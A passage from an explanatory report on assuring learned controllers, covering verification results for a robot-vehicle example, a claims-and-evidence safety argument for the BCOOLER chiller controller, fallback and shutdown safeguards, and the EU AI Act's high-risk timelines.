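| | Required | Developers' tests | Random tests | Tests starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
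| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The verification team calculated the results in the last column from a simplified probability model, which it estimated from 5,000 runs. Those runs used the same policy and simulator as the random tests, so the close agreement between the two sets of results adds little independent support.

The example does show the value of a hidden verification plan. The controller met every requirement in the developers' tests, which placed objects at random. When the other team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, its time in unsafe zones rose above the limit. Equivalent tests for a chiller plant would start with the supply water close to its limit, or with one chiller out of service.

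The test results leave it uncertain whether the requirements were met. With 1,000 runs, a success rate of 60.2 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60. The failure at 57.6 percent is also uncertain, with a margin of about 6 points. The requirement for unsafe zones limits the time on each mission, but the tests report an average across missions. With an average of 15.9 time steps, many missions could have exceeded the limit of 20.

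The study also contains a specification error. Its printed formulas for model checking swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Taken literally, they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but the same error in a verifier's input would produce a proof of the wrong property. Someone who didn't write the formulas should read them before anyone relies on the result.

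Imrie and colleagues' example ends when they recommend returning to stage 3. They describe stage 6 but don't carry it out, and they assume the simulator perfectly copies the vehicle's world. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. The example shows that the method can stop a flawed controller, but it doesn't show a team repairing one, putting it into service or keeping the argument up to date through daily retraining.

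### A safety argument for a chiller controller

The same structure applies to a building. The imaginary argument below supports moving a controller like BCOOLER from a supervised trial to routine operation. The supply water should normally stay at or below 45°F, and the building's equipment starts to fail if the water reaches 50°F.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
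| Every setpoint that reaches the equipment is within its permitted range | The search generates no others, and the building system rejected out-of-range commands in a test | The manager listed every range and entered it correctly | A missing or mistyped limit |
| The network predicts the effect of each setting well enough to compare actions | It passes the unit tests for every listed relationship, and a verifier has proved the direction of the main effects | The expected effects still fit the plant | Relationships nobody listed, and unusual combinations of settings |
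| The water rarely gets warm enough to force a return to the rule-based controller | 45 days of live control without a forced return | Future days resemble those in the trial | A heatwave or a broken chiller |
| After a forced return, the rule-based controller keeps the water below 50°F | 20 practice handovers without a failure, some with a chiller switched off | The thermometer is right, and the practice conditions were realistic | A sensor fault, or worse conditions than the team practised |

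The last two claims work together, since the water reaches 50°F only if a forced return happens and the rule-based controller then fails to cope. After 45 clear days, the rate of forced returns could still be as high as 6.4 percent per day. By the same calculation, 20 successful practice handovers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9 percent. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.064 \times 0.139 \approx 0.009$$

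or about one serious failure every 110 days, with at least 90 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher. The true rate may be far lower. A year without a forced return and 90 successful practice handovers would lower the figure to about one serious failure in ten years. Evidence for one in a hundred years would take about three years and 300 handovers, with no important change to the network or the plant in that time. A hospital that needs such a low rate would do better with an argument based on equipment, such as a spare chiller or a tank of cold water that can cover the load while operators respond.

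Writing the argument down shows where more work would help most. Better unit tests, for example, would strengthen the second claim but not the first, which depends on the manager's list. The argument also depends on what the controller commands. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the role of reinforcement learning in a building's control system has to be argued for rather than assumed. A team can start with a modest role. For example, it could let the controller adjust only the condenser-water temperature, by no more than 2°F from the rule-based setting and only in mild weather, and then widen its authority as evidence accumulates.

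### Safeguards during operation

Live safeguards have to deal with the risks that remain. At BCOOLER's sites the rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch. After that, control could go back in several ways:

- The system returned to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount.
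- It did the same if BCOOLER produced no action, whether because of a software bug or conflicting limits.
- The developers and the building-system provider could each switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. As a further safeguard, the building system ran its own checks on each action.

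The operator consented to BCOOLER as a whole, not to each action. BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is too many for anyone to examine carefully. The switch is useful when someone already suspects a problem.

Automatic return acts only after the water has become too warm, so it has to leave enough time to recover. If the water must stay below $T_{\max}$, warms by $r$ degrees per minute and keeps warming for $d$ minutes after the handover, the return has to happen at or below

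$$T_{\text{return}} = T_{\max} - r\,d$$

Suppose the maximum is 50°F, the water warms by 0.3°F per minute and another chiller takes 10 minutes to start cooling. Control then has to be handed back to the rule-based controller by the time the water reaches 47°F. But under ASHRAE's model rules, another chiller starts only after the water has been too warm for 15 minutes. If that timer begins at the handover, the delay is 25 minutes and the handover has to happen at 42.5°F, which is well within normal operation. The handover procedure therefore needs to start the extra chiller immediately. A rule-based controller that has run a building safely for years has usually dealt only with states its own actions produced, and it may never have taken over a plant already in trouble.

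Safeguards can also fail together with the controller when they rely on the same sensor. Luo and colleagues found sensors in the historical data that were stuck on one reading. If the supply thermometer sticks at 44°F, the network will accept warmer setpoints and the automatic return will not trigger. The rule-based controller would do no better with the same reading. A second thermometer on a separate circuit protects against this. BCOOLER's software filled short gaps in the data with recent readings, which kept the controller running but meant it briefly acted on old information.

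Other harm develops too slowly to trigger any of these safeguards. Extra starts that wear out a compressor, or air that stays slightly too humid for weeks, may never exceed a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Someone has to look for these problems in the maintenance records and the occupants' complaints.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires evidence for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. A building controller can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must be assessed by an independent body. It can also have a use that is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information site, these include safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

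For most building controllers, the question is therefore whether they count as safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so an energy-saving purpose alone doesn't keep a controller out of the high-risk class.

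The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples from heating. AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only adjusts heating schedules is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, but the amended Act draws the same distinction. The draft also counts drifting performance as a malfunction, requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility, and covers AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service.

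By this reasoning, a controller that can only make an office stuffy or expensive to cool is not a safety component. A controller whose failure could shut an operating theatre might be one, but it would be high-risk only if it also met the other conditions of one of the two routes. The list of sensitive uses includes the supply of heating, which covers district heating, but the Service Desk's summary doesn't mention cooling. The summary's example from cloud computing centres is a system that controls fire alarms.

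For high-risk systems, the amended Act requires training, validation and test data that meet set quality criteria. It also requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities and independent assessors enough information to check it. Neither provision requires a particular method, such as a unit test, a formal proof or a live trial, but the documentation could include the results of all three.

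These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Providers that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development.

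*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's requirements, including those on data and documentation, therefore do not apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

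Functional-safety standards, which govern the electronics and software that people rely on to prevent accidents, do not suit learned controllers well. Imrie and colleagues write that conventional standards have traditionally failed to address machine learning's particular features, and they cite proposals to adapt ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. A building team can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving protective functions, such as a chiller's automatic shutdown at high pressure, to conventional devices that the learned controller cannot override.
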